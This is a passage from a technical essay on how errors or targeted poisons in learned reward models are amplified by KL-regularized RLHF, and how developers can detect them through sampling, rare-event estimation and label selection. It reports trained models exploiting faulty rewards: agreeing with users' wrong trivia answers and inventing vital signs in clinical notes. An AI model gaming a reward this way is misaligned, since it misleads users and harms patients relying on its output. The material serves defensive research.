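Developers usually test a reward on samples from the reference model, where the poisoned region, A, may hardly ever appear. If the reward overrates A by δ and A has reference mass m, the average error on such samples is m·δ and the mean squared error is m·δ². In the running example with the larger error, these are 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 and 0.001 × 2² = 0.004. The same reward has much larger errors on the outputs of the policy trained with it:

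| Outputs drawn from | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Poisoned policy, β = 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| Poisoned policy, β = 0.1 | 1.91 | 3.83 |

At β = 0.1, training multiplies the average error by 957. With the smaller error of 0.5, the same training reduces the average from 0.0005 to about 0.000003, because the bad recommendation becomes rarer. The two rewards differ by only 0.0015 in the test but lead to opposite outcomes.

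Testing how well the reward ranks answers does little to reveal the poison. If developers draw pairs of answers from the reference model, only 0.2% of the pairs contain one answer from A and one from outside it, so the poison can lower ranking accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The reward's ordinary errors also make the poison hard to detect. Suppose these errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The poison raises this to 0.254. In a test on 1,000 outputs, the measured value varies by about 0.011 from one sample to another, which is too much for a rise of 0.004 to be noticed. Reducing that variation to half the rise would take about 31,000 labelled outputs.

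### When a low test error is enough

As Liu and colleagues explain, a reward can be accurate on average and still produce a bad policy, because optimization concentrates on outputs whose rewards are far too high. In their 2025 paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low test error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed test error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward with that error can produce a bad policy. Similar failures can occur even when training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model.

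For a uniform error and constant clean rewards, the threshold error gives an exact version of both results. If the average test error is t, then δ = t/m. The poisoned region reaches half of all answers when δ is at least the threshold error, which means

m · [gap + β · ln((1 − m)/m)] ≤ t,

where the gap is again the clean reward of B minus that of A. The left-hand side approaches zero as m does, so for any t above zero, a sufficiently rare region satisfies the condition. With a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, an average error of 0.0017 is enough if m = 0.001, and 0.0000024 is enough if m is one in a million. A larger β raises the required error but cannot remove the problem if the reward is unbounded, because t/m grows much faster than ln(1/m) as m shrinks.

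The same condition guarantees that a low enough test error rules out every dangerous region, provided no output is rarer than some minimum probability. For language models, that minimum is extremely small. To rule out a poison on one long mathematical answer, with the log-probability of −1,400 calculated earlier, the average error would have to be below about 10⁻⁶⁰⁶.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a cleverer use of the same reward cannot avoid the problem entirely. They consider any method that can draw answers from the reference model, read their probabilities and score them with an imperfect reward. Let E² be the reward's mean squared error on the reference model's outputs, and let C be the average of π/π_ref over the outputs of some better policy π. For any such method, there is a case in which it falls short of π by at least

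¼ · √(C · E²)

in true reward. In the running example E² is 0.004, and a policy confined to a region with a reference mass of 0.001 has C = 1,000, so the shortfall can be at least 0.5. The reason is that a rare, high-scoring region might be excellent or merely overrated. A method that sees only scores has to treat both cases alike, so it loses in one of them.

An exponential average of the error is more informative than a plain one. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) considers the average ratio of clean to poisoned probability over the clean policy's outputs, which is large when the poisoned policy neglects good answers. It proves that this ratio is at most the square of

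E[exp(|e − b|/β)],

where e is the reward error, E is the average over the clean policy and b is any constant. In the running example at β = 0.1, the plain average of the error over the clean policy is only 0.00000009. The best choice of b gives a bound of 88, and the actual ratio is 23. But developers can't estimate the exponential average from ordinary samples either, since nearly all of it comes from outputs they will not see.

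### How many samples it takes

The chance of seeing A at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 0.001, it is 9.5% with 100 samples, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. If m is one in a million, 3,000 samples have a 0.3% chance of including A.

If n samples contain nothing from A, the 95% upper limit on m is the value at which this result would occur 5% of the time. Solving (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives m ≈ ln(20)/n, or about 3/n.

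This limit tells us how many samples we need to rule out a given amount of harm. To be 95% confident that an error of δ would leave A with at most a share s of the trained model's answers, we need about

3 · [(1 − s)/s] · exp((δ − gap)/β)

samples with no sighting. For the bad recommendation with δ = 2 and s = 1%, this is about 2,200 samples at β = 0.5 and 6.5 million at β = 0.1. If the error might be 3 instead of 2, the second figure rises to about 140 billion. Every increase of β in the possible error multiplies the number of samples by e.

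Someone must also recognize the bad answer when it appears. Labelling 3,000 answers by hand is expensive, but the corrupted reward can help, because a poison large enough to take over the policy usually ranks A near the top. In the running example with δ = 2, bad recommendations score 1 and everything else scores 0. Developers can draw 3,000 answers, score them automatically and check only the highest-scoring few. They still need to draw just as many answers, and the method works less well if many good answers score as highly as the bad ones.

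### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Plain sampling with n samples gives almost no information about probabilities far below 1/n. As Wu and Hilton point out, the estimate is nearly always zero, so it cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. At β = 0.1, the threshold errors for those two probabilities differ by 2.3.

If a single token defines the region, developers can use the model's token probabilities instead of waiting for the token to appear. They sample ordinary answers and record the probability that the token comes next at each position until it first appears. They then add up these probabilities within each answer, and the average sum across answers estimates the probability that the token appears at all. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to obtain reliable reference values for events as rare as 10⁻⁹. The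 method does not work for regions defined by meaning, such as all misleading recommendations of a product.

Importance sampling is more general. Developers sample from a second model, called the proposal, that produces the outputs of interest more often than the reference model does. They then weight each output by its reference probability divided by its proposal probability, which makes the estimate correct on average. Suppose A has a reference mass of 0.001, and the proposal produces A half the time without changing the relative probabilities of the outputs in A. Each sampled output in A then has a weight of 0.002, and 100 samples estimate A's reference mass with a typical error of 10%. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 samples for the same accuracy.

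Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this method to harmful answers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. In an ordinary test, where the model answered each request once and always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling matched the estimates from this larger test with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

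Part of the rise to 74% could come from mistakes by the automatic judge that labelled the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake across 10,000 harmless answers. The judge has to be more accurate when the outputs being sought are rarer. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

An estimate for one prompt may not apply to another prompt with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times. For one request to Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. If a poisoned region's reference mass differed this much between two wordings of a prompt, its threshold error at β = 0.1 would differ by about 1.95.

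The method of Yang and colleagues can estimate the probabilities of much rarer events. It trains the proposal by adjusting a copy of the model's weights until the event becomes common, and limits the adjustment when a few samples begin to dominate the estimate. They tested it on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 samples to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Training each proposal took another 38,400 samples. With 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

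An error of that size is acceptable for calculating a threshold, since it changes the result by only 0.28 at β = 0.1.

A more serious failure occurs when the proposal misses part of the region. Suppose 90% of bad recommendations use a wording that the proposal almost never produces. The estimate of m will then usually be about a tenth of the true value, and repeated runs will agree, so nothing will look wrong. Very rarely, a run will include the missing wording, which has an enormous weight, and the estimate will jump far above the true value. Yang and colleagues therefore judge estimators by the error that 95% of their estimates stay within, since an average of squared errors depends heavily on whether such a jump occurs.

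Parulekar and Liu found other failures when they compared methods for estimating how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular token. Importance sampling over inputs often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero. A method that recombines parts of the model's internal activations, treating them as independent, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, six stages that each have a probability of 0.1 given the one before make an event with a probability of one in a million. This method's estimates were less biased but more scattered across tokens.

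The best of these methods depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Parulekar and Liu's method usually did best when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the method that overestimates did better when they penalized underestimates heavily. For a poisoned region, the worst mistake is a false estimate of zero, because it implies that no error could make the region common.

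All of these methods require a description of the event. Developers can use them to check for a suspected weakness, such as a tendency to recommend one product, but not to discover an unknown one.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Training a model on a poisoned reward makes outputs in the poisoned region common, so developers can look for them among that model's outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues study how to choose outputs for labelling before the final training run. In their setup, developers start with a reward that is easy to compute, called the judge, and draw n outputs from some distribution ρ. Experts label these outputs with the true reward h, and the developers use the labels to correct the judge. They then train the model on the corrected reward r.

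With β as defined here, which is the inverse of theirs, their bound on the loss under the true objective is

loss ≤ (C / 2β) · Var_ρ(h − r),

where Var_ρ is the variance over outputs drawn from ρ. Imagine changing the reward gradually from r to h, with an optimal policy at each step. C is the largest ratio of any output's probability under any of these policies to its probability under ρ. The bound follows from their earlier formula for the loss as an average of variances, because each of those variances is at most C times the variance under ρ.

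In the running example with δ = 2, β = 0.1 and no correction, the error's variance on reference samples is only 0.004. But C is 957, because the poisoned policy makes outputs in A that much more likely, so the bound is 19. The actual loss is 1.60. The bound is loose here, but it shows that developers need to control C as well as the test error.

C depends on the unknown true reward, so Dandapanthula and colleagues minimize its worst case over a set of plausible rewards. Each reward in the set has an optimal policy, and for each output they take the highest probability that any of these policies gives it. They then rescale these values to sum to one and call the result the envelope distribution. A 1987 theorem by Shtarkov shows that no other ρ has a smaller worst-case C.

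Their set contains every reward whose difference from the judge has a range of at most S and a variance of at most M² over the outputs of the judge-optimized model, meaning the optimal policy for the uncorrected judge. If that model gives an output the probability s, the output's envelope value before rescaling is

s / (s + (1 − s) · exp(−σ/β)), where σ is the smaller of M/√(s(1 − s)) and S.

In this formula, p' is the poisoned mass, s is the clean mass and σ is the error size. The envelope raises the probabilities of rare outputs relative to common ones. To sample from it, developers can draw outputs from the judge-optimized model and keep the rarer ones more often. This can be slow when S/β is large. In one small simulation at β = 0.5, keeping one output would have taken about 240,000 draws. Developers can avoid so many draws by adding a bonus to the reward and training a model on the total,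 but Dandapanthula and colleagues have tested that method only on small sets of outputs.

### Would a targeted poison satisfy the assumption?

The guarantee for the envelope assumes that the true reward lies near the judge in the sense set by S and M, and that the corrected reward does too. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot verify this. A uniform poison meets the condition on the true reward if

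δ ≤ S and p'(1 − p')δ² ≤ M².

For the running example with δ = 2 and β = 0.1, this requires S to be at least 2 and M to be at least 0.41. The variance condition is easy to satisfy when the policy almost always produces outputs with poisoned rewards, because nearly all the outputs then have the same error.

Whether a targeted poison qualifies therefore depends mainly on whether the reward is bounded. If the judge, the corrected reward and the true reward all lie between 0 and 1, no difference between two of them can have a range above 2 or a variance above 1, so setting S = 2 and M = 1 covers every poison. Both of the paper's experiments use settings wide enough for this. If the judge is a reward model with no upper limit, an attacker can exceed any S that the developers choose. Such a large poison would be easy to find among the judge-optimized model's outputs, but the envelope might then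 include too few of the good answers.

### Many rare bad outputs

Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate how many labels developers need in a simplified model of reward hacking. The judge scores the one good output 0 and each bad output γ instead of −1. The K bad outputs are equally likely under the reference model and have a total probability of m. Each label corrects the judge's score only for the labeled output.

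Take K = 1,000 wordings of the bad recommendation, with m = 0.001, γ = 1 and β = 0.1. This is the running example with δ = 2, with the bad recommendation divided into individual wordings. For 95% confidence, their theorem gives these results:

| Source of labelled outputs | Number of labels | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | up to 1.87 million | bad answers still at least 21% |
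| Envelope | at least 19,800 | every wording corrected |
| Any distribution | up to 1,870 | bad answers still at least 21% |

The reference model produces a bad wording only once in a thousand samples, and many of those samples repeat wordings that already have a label. The envelope gives each bad wording a probability of at least about 1 in 2,000. In the last row, even a distribution designed with full knowledge of the bad wordings would need thousands of labels, because independent draws often repeat the same wordings.

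A real reward model or written rubric generalizes from one wording to others, so actual label counts could be far lower. They could also be higher, since the calculation includes only one good output. In simulations with more rare but harmless outputs, the envelope needed more labels because it treats harmless and harmful rare outputs the same until someone labels them.

### The sycophancy and clinical-note experiments

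Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on the trivia questions described earlier, where the judge rewards agreement with the user's wrong answer. They used 58 questions with verified answers, again at β = 0.25. Each label replaced the judge's score for one answer with the true reward.

| Source of labelled answers | Error rate after 256 draws | Average draws to label all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|
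| No labels | 37.7% | – |
| Reference model | 33.5% | more than 14,000 |
| Judge-optimized model | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

The wrong answers are the ones whose scores need correcting, but the reference model's samples rarely include them. Labeling the first 58 distinct answers it samples reduces the error rate only to 36.9%, while labeling 58 distinct answers sampled from the envelope reduces it to 19.4%. Once all 116 answers are labeled, the error rate is 0.06% regardless of how they were sampled.

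The clinical experiment used actual training, in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote notes from transcripts of medical appointments. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored how complete the notes were, and it gave credit for recorded vital signs even when Qwen3-4B had invented them. In one case the doctor said only that the vital signs were normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other measurements, and the judge gave it full marks.

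To correct the judge, a stronger model rewrote its scoring rubric after seeing eight labelled notes, drawn from either the reference model or the envelope. Dandapanthula and colleagues then trained the note-writing model with DPO, using three random seeds. Another strong model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the "true" quality scores in place of physicians. The results after 128 updates were:

| Model | Quality, 0 to 1 | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
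|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Trained, rubric corrected with reference samples | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Trained, rubric corrected with envelope samples | 0.658 | 1.0% |

The quality difference between the two trained models was 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. After 32 updates, both models invented three or more vital signs in 0.5% of notes, so a short trial run would not have shown which rubric was faulty. The rubrics based on envelope samples gave the lowest vital-signs score to any note with an invented measurement, while those based on reference samples only reduced the score.

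An earlier version with different models and a single seed gave a similar result. Training on the uncorrected judge raised the rate of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 0.8% to 22.1%. Correcting the judge with reference samples left the rate at 17.4%, while correcting it with envelope samples reduced the rate to 0.2%.

### Labelling the optimized model's outputs directly

In the clinical results, most of the benefit came from examining samples from an optimized model, and the results do not show that the envelope's reweighting is necessary. After 64 updates, 29 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs when the rubric was based on reference samples, compared with 4 for the envelope and 1 for unweighted samples from the judge-optimized model. The two better methods had 17 of their 24 labelled notes in common.

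Reweighting matters more when the judge overrates several kinds of output by different amounts. In a simulation with four bad outputs that the judge scored 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, the judge-optimized model produced almost only the first. Labelling its outputs corrected that error but left the other three for the next training run to exploit. The envelope revealed all four errors. Samples from the judge-optimized model also miss cases where the judge underrates ordinary good answers, because that model no longer produces them. Samples from the reference model show this error easily, so labelling some outputs from each model would catch both this error and a single kind of overrated output.

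The sign rule suggests that training a disposable model with a smaller β than the final one would reveal the error in fewer samples. In the running example with δ = 2, a policy trained at β = 0.5 gives the bad recommendation 0.73% of the time, so a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 400 samples. At β = 0.1, a single sample has a 96% chance of showing it. This works only if training reaches the region containing the bad recommendation and other high-scoring answers don't take up most of the probability.

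Developers can also reuse labels they already have. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to labelled outputs that the policy has become more likely to produce. This method improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. In the running example at β = 0.1, a labelled output from A would eventually have a weight of 957, and any other output a weight of 0.04. But if the developers labelled 1,000 samples from the reference model, there is a 37% chance that none came from A, in which case reweighting cannot correct an error on A.

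## Whether trained models follow the formula

The odds multiplier exp(δ/β) describes the exact optimum of the training objective. A trained model matches it if training reaches that optimum, the code applies the intended KL penalty, a reward on one prompt does not affect behaviour on others, and the reference model stays fixed. Real training runs often break at least one of these conditions. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) similarly states that, in attacks on learned reward models, a known error in the reward does not by itself determine the final policy, which may also depend on the training algorithm, the KL penalty and the type of model.

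### Stopping before the optimum

Mirror ascent, an idealized training procedure, reaches the optimum along a path made up entirely of exponential tilts. Each step multiplies every output's probability by the exponential of its current score and rescales. *Rate or Fate?* derives this step for fixed scores. For the penalized objective, the score is the reward minus the current KL deduction, so with step size η the next policy is

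π_next(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(η · [r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]).

Suppose the current policy is π_ref · exp(a · r), rescaled, for some weight a. The log ratio is then a · r minus a constant, so the bracket equals (1 − βa) · r plus a constant. The next policy is another tilt, with weight a + η(1 − βa). Training starts at the reference model, where a = 0, so after t steps the weight is

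a_t = (1 − (1 − ηβ)^t)/β.

If ηβ is below one, the weight rises steadily towards 1/β. Stopping after t steps gives exactly the optimum for a larger KL coefficient, 1/a_t. For the running example with δ = 2, β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the path is:

| Steps | Effective KL coefficient | Odds multiplier | Poisoned mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 6.8 | 0.26% |
| 50 | 0.253 | 2,700 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.158 | 320,000 | 36% |
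| 200 | 0.115 | 33 million | 85% |
| 500 | 0.101 | 425 million | 95% |
| Optimum | 0.1 | 485 million | 96% |

Stopping early limits the effect of this error, but it increases the effect of an error too small to make the bad recommendation score highest. With δ = 0.5, the bad recommendation makes up 0.014% of answers after 50 steps and 0.00067% at the optimum.

Without a penalty, the weight is ηt and grows without limit. At η = 0.1, 100 steps give the same policy as the optimum for β = 0.1, and 1,000 steps give the optimum for β = 0.01. In a run with β = 0, the number of steps therefore plays the role of the KL coefficient. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, confirmed this on a model small enough to calculate every probability. After 400 steps at η = 0.05 without a penalty, the weight was 20, and the policy was the optimum for β = 0.05.

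### How policy gradients differ

Most RLHF uses policy gradients, which adjust a model's parameters instead of its probabilities. In the simplest case, each output has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Mirror ascent changes each output's score according to how far its reward is above or below average. A policy gradient also multiplies this change by the output's current probability, so a rare output's score barely moves at first.

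To show how much this matters, the table gives the training time (steps times learning rate) that A needs to reach half of all answers. Here A and B are single outputs, A's corrupted reward is 1 higher than B's, each step is very small, and there is no KL penalty.

| Reference mass, m | Mirror ascent | Policy gradient | Policy gradient with rewards divided by their standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
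| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 506 | 32 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 500,000 | 1,000 |

The last column follows from the equation for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* and assumes that each group of sampled answers is large enough to represent the policy. A thousandfold drop in reference mass raises the threshold error at β = 0.1 by only 0.69, but it makes plain policy-gradient training about 1,000 times slower. A short run may therefore leave a very rare poisoned region rare even when that region would dominate the optimum. Real networks share parameters between outputs, so A can also rise sooner if training reinforces similar answers.

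Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a more general result for language models. The time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is over the starting model's outputs to each prompt, averaged across the training prompts. In the running example with δ = 2, the corrupted reward has a variance of 0.001. If m were one in a million, the variance would be a thousand times smaller and this minimum time ten times longer. The actual time can be much longer than the minimum, as the table shows. Differences among ordinary answers also add to the variance, so a high variance does not mean that training will quickly find the poisoned region.

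The result implies that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a language model poorly if it gives likely answers almost the same reward. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models, using a stronger reward model as the "ground truth". One of the training rewards ranked answers exactly as the ground truth did but with smaller differences between them. Its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary reward models. The ordinary models ranked 59% to 66% of the starting model's answer pairs correctly, yet the perfectly accurate reward raised the ground-truth score much more slowly.

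Across the rewards tested, variance correlated at 0.98 with the first epoch's gain in the training reward and at 0.83 with its gain in the ground-truth score. With longer training, the ground-truth score under an inaccurate reward levelled off sooner and could decline. An inaccurate reward can therefore look better than an accurate one in a short trial.

Policy gradients also fail to preserve the ratio between two equally rewarded outputs, which a tilt would keep constant. Li and colleagues show that when each output has its own score and there is no penalty, the log ratio of two correct answers changes at a speed proportional to

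(π₁ − π₂) · (1 − V),

where V is the share of answers that receive a reward. The more common answer pulls ahead until nearly every answer is correct. This may help explain why, when GX-Chen and colleagues gave the numbers 1 and 2 the same reward, one of them nearly disappeared. Chance also plays a part. *Rate or Fate?* compares the use of small groups of samples to genetic drift in a small population, with random fluctuations that shrink only as the square root of the group size.

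Training does not directly reinforce a region it never samples. If the reference model gives A a probability of 0.001, only 0.8% of groups of eight answers sampled from that model include one from A.

### Whether the code applies the intended penalty

Training programs estimate the KL divergence from samples, and an estimator can have the right average but still push the model in the wrong direction. Besides the log ratio discussed earlier, Shah and colleagues tested a second common estimator. Its value at each sampled token is

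π_ref/π − 1 + ln(π/π_ref),

which has the same average as the log ratio but is never negative and usually varies less. A program can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it to the training loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two open models, on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1, and compared all four combinations.

| Estimator | Where the program applies it | Average gradient | Result |
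|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| Log ratio | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| Second estimator | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| Second estimator | Loss | That of a reversed KL penalty at each token | Stable |

The last combination matters most in practice because GRPO made it popular. Up to a constant that averages out, it pushes down a sampled token's log-probability with a strength of 1 − π_ref/π, but the correct strength is ln(π/π_ref). The two are almost equal for small changes in probability. But if a token's probability has risen from 0.001 under the reference model to 0.5, the correct strength is 6.2 and the actual strength is 0.998. The actual strength can never exceed one, however unlikely the token was under the reference model.

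For single-token answers, this is exactly the reversed KL penalty discussed earlier, which gives almost no protection against errors on rare outputs. For longer answers, the optimum is harder to calculate because the code applies the penalty token by token to text the current policy generated. In either case, plugging a published β into exp(δ/β) can be misleading unless the report also describes how the code applies the penalty.

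The correct combination also gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's relative gain in accuracy over the second estimator in the loss averaged 6% on mathematics tests and was 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. These experiments used an accurate checker, so they show that a wrong gradient lowers accuracy, but not how it affects a poisoned region.

Large training runs often save time by generating answers with a slightly outdated copy of the policy. In that case, none of the four combinations has the correct gradient for the divergence between whole outputs. Even so, in Shah and colleagues' tests with β = 0.005, the two stable combinations prevented instability that occurred without a penalty.

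### Noisy rewards and the interior equilibrium

In the account given by *Rate or Fate?*, a KL penalty turns total collapse under an unreliable checker into a stable mixture of right and wrong answers. The paper's main quantity is J, the probability that the checker accepts a right answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Without a penalty, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero if J is positive, rises towards one if J is negative, and has no consistent trend if J is zero.

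The tilt formula gives similar results. If the errors are random, right answers earn J more on average than wrong ones, so the optimum multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by exp(−J/β). Suppose the reference model is wrong half the time and β = 0.1. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones reduces the share of wrong answers to 0.09%. A checker that accepts 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones raises it to 73%. As β approaches zero, the share approaches 0% with the first checker and 100% with the second.

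The equilibrium in *Rate or Fate?* moves in the same direction but is not the tilt. If b is the share of wrong answers and b_ref its value under the reference model, the equilibrium satisfies

β · [ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(b_ref/(1 − b_ref))] = −J · η · C · b(1 − b)/s.

Here η is the learning rate, s is the standard deviation of the reward, and C measures how concentrated the right and wrong answers are on a few solutions. For the tilt, the right-hand side would be −J. The factor b(1 − b) reflects how slowly policy gradients respond when one kind of answer is rare, but the paper's equation slows the effect of the reward more than that of the penalty. With only one right and one wrong answer, exact gradient ascent on the whole penalized objective would slow both equally and end at the tilt.

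The difference is large when a misleading checker has made right answers rare. As β shrinks, their share falls exponentially in 1/β under the formula, but only about as fast as β · ln(1/β) in the paper's model. A small penalty therefore looks much better at preserving right answers in that model than under the formula.

The paper's experiments don't show which is closer to practice, because they all used β = 0. Each run trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with test results flipped at random. Accuracy started near 12.8%. After 1,410 steps it was 20.8% with an accurate checker, 18.6% at J = 0.7 and 13.4% at J = 0. With a checker slightly worse than chance (J = −0.1), it fell to 0.16%. The formula predicts such a collapse when there is no penalty.

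### Rewards that spread to other prompts

In OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's creature metaphors, a reward on some prompts also changed behaviour on others. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The "Nerdy" personality, the only one with the faulty reward, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

These figures imply that goblins appeared far more often per response under the Nerdy personality than elsewhere:

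(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 26.7/0.342 ≈ 78.

The odds multiplier exp(δ/β) compares two policies on the same prompt, one trained with the reward error and one without it. This 78-fold difference compares different prompts under a reward that had the error throughout, so it can't be used to calculate δ as β · ln(78), or about 4.4β. The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, so the model would probably have mentioned goblins more often under them even with a clean reward. People who choose that personality may also ask different questions. Finally, OpenAI counted mentions, and one response can contain several.

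The comparison group was also contaminated, since mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt. Such similar increases leave the ratio between the two groups almost unchanged, however large the increases are. Most of the 78-fold difference could therefore have existed before the faulty reward had any effect.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised training data, so shared parameters may explain only part of the spread.

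Li and colleagues isolated the effect of shared parameters in a much smaller experiment. They trained a network with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication questions, each with 100 possible answers. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. Both earned the same reward, so at the optimum the wrong answer's share of accepted answers should have stayed at its starting average of 12.8%. They varied how many questions had the same accepted wrong answer.

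When every question had its own wrong answer, the wrong answer's share fell to 2.5%. When all 64 questions had the same wrong answer, its share averaged 16.0% over ten runs, but ranged from 2% to 56%. With three times the learning rate, the shared wrong answer's share rose in all ten runs, gaining about 60 percentage points. Training on a question where a wrong answer is accepted makes that answer more likely on other questions too, and training on a question where it is rejected makes it less likely. When every question had its own copy of the network, the number of questions sharing a wrong answer no longer affected its share.

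An error's total size is therefore a poor guide to its effect. In another test, the starting model made two kinds of mistake that the checker accepted, one common to all the questions and one different for each. Correcting the checker for either kind removed the same number of errors. Accuracy after training was 98.7% with the common mistake corrected and 90.9% with the scattered ones corrected. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

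### Resetting the reference model

When developers replace the reference model with the current policy after each round of training, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, the changes in log odds add up. An error of δ repeated over K complete rounds therefore multiplies the odds of the poisoned region by

exp(Kδ/β),

relative to K rounds with the clean reward. In the running example with δ = 2 and β = 0.5, the share of bad recommendations after each of five rounds is 0.73%, 5.2%, 29%, 75% and 96%. The fifth figure is the optimum for a single round at β = 0.1.

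Resets also make an error harder to undo. If the reference model is fixed, training to the optimum on a corrected reward gives the clean policy, whatever happened earlier, but resets leave the earlier error in the reference model. After three rounds with the faulty reward and two with the corrected one, the bad recommendation still makes up 0.73% of answers, compared with 0.0000045% after five clean rounds.

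Several recent training recipes reset the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces it with a recent snapshot of the policy and restarts the optimizer, because otherwise the KL term comes to dominate the loss and progress slows. The formula leads us to expect some of this slowing near the optimum, where the penalty balances the reward, and a reset removes that balance. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) resets the reference model late in training, when the model has to reason almost entirely in the target language. Removing both the reset and the KL penalty substantially reduced performance.

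Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the same rule that K rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/K. They tested it by training Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the true reward. One run used β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps, and the other used β = 0.06 with no resets. By the rule, the runs should match after five resets. At that point their training rewards were roughly similar, but the true reward was much higher in the run with resets.

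If both runs had reached the same optimum, their true rewards would also have matched. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes. In their experiments, long rounds led to parameters where small changes had less effect on the reward, and the reward model was more accurate on the resulting outputs. Gradually lowering β without resetting the reference also helped, but less. Their program also applied the KL estimate in the loss, so training may not have targeted the exact tilt in either run. The rule describes the cumulative pressure from a reward error, but it is not enough to predict how good the resulting model will be.

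### Sampling temperature and random environments

Developers can also change the output probabilities after training by sampling at a temperature T. If the temperature applies to whole outputs, it raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales, which raises the odds between any two outputs to the same power. An odds multiplier of exp(δ/β) becomes exp(δ/(βT)). In the running example with δ = 2 and β = 0.1, T = 0.5 would square the odds of 22 to 1 if A and B were single outputs, raising the share of bad recommendations from 96% to 99.8%.

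Regions that contain many outputs do not follow this rule exactly. If the bad recommendation had 1,000 equally likely wordings and there were only one good answer, the same temperature would reduce the recommendation's share to 33%, because each wording's small probability is squared separately. Most software applies the temperature to each token instead of the whole output, which generally gives different results. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely openings, the first with one possible continuation and the second with two equally likely ones. A temperature of 0.5 on whole outputs raises the first opening's probability to two thirds, while the same temperature on each token leaves it at one half.

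The formula for whole outputs also fails when part of the sequence is outside the model's control, such as a user's reply or the result of a web search. Tilting complete conversations would make lucky search results more likely, which no policy can do. The optimum has to be calculated step by step, using the soft value of each situation s:

V(s) = β · ln Σ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β).

The sum is over the model's possible actions a, and Q(s, a) is the expected immediate reward plus the ordinary average of V over the situations that may follow. The exponential applies only to the model's own choices.

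Suppose a reward overrates an action by 2, but only when a random event with probability one half follows it. Since the model cannot influence the event, the error in Q is the average, 1. At β = 0.1, the odds multiplier is then exp(10), or about 22,000. If the model could choose between the two outcomes and the reference model gave them equal probability, the multiplier would be about 240 million.

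### Experiments that vary β

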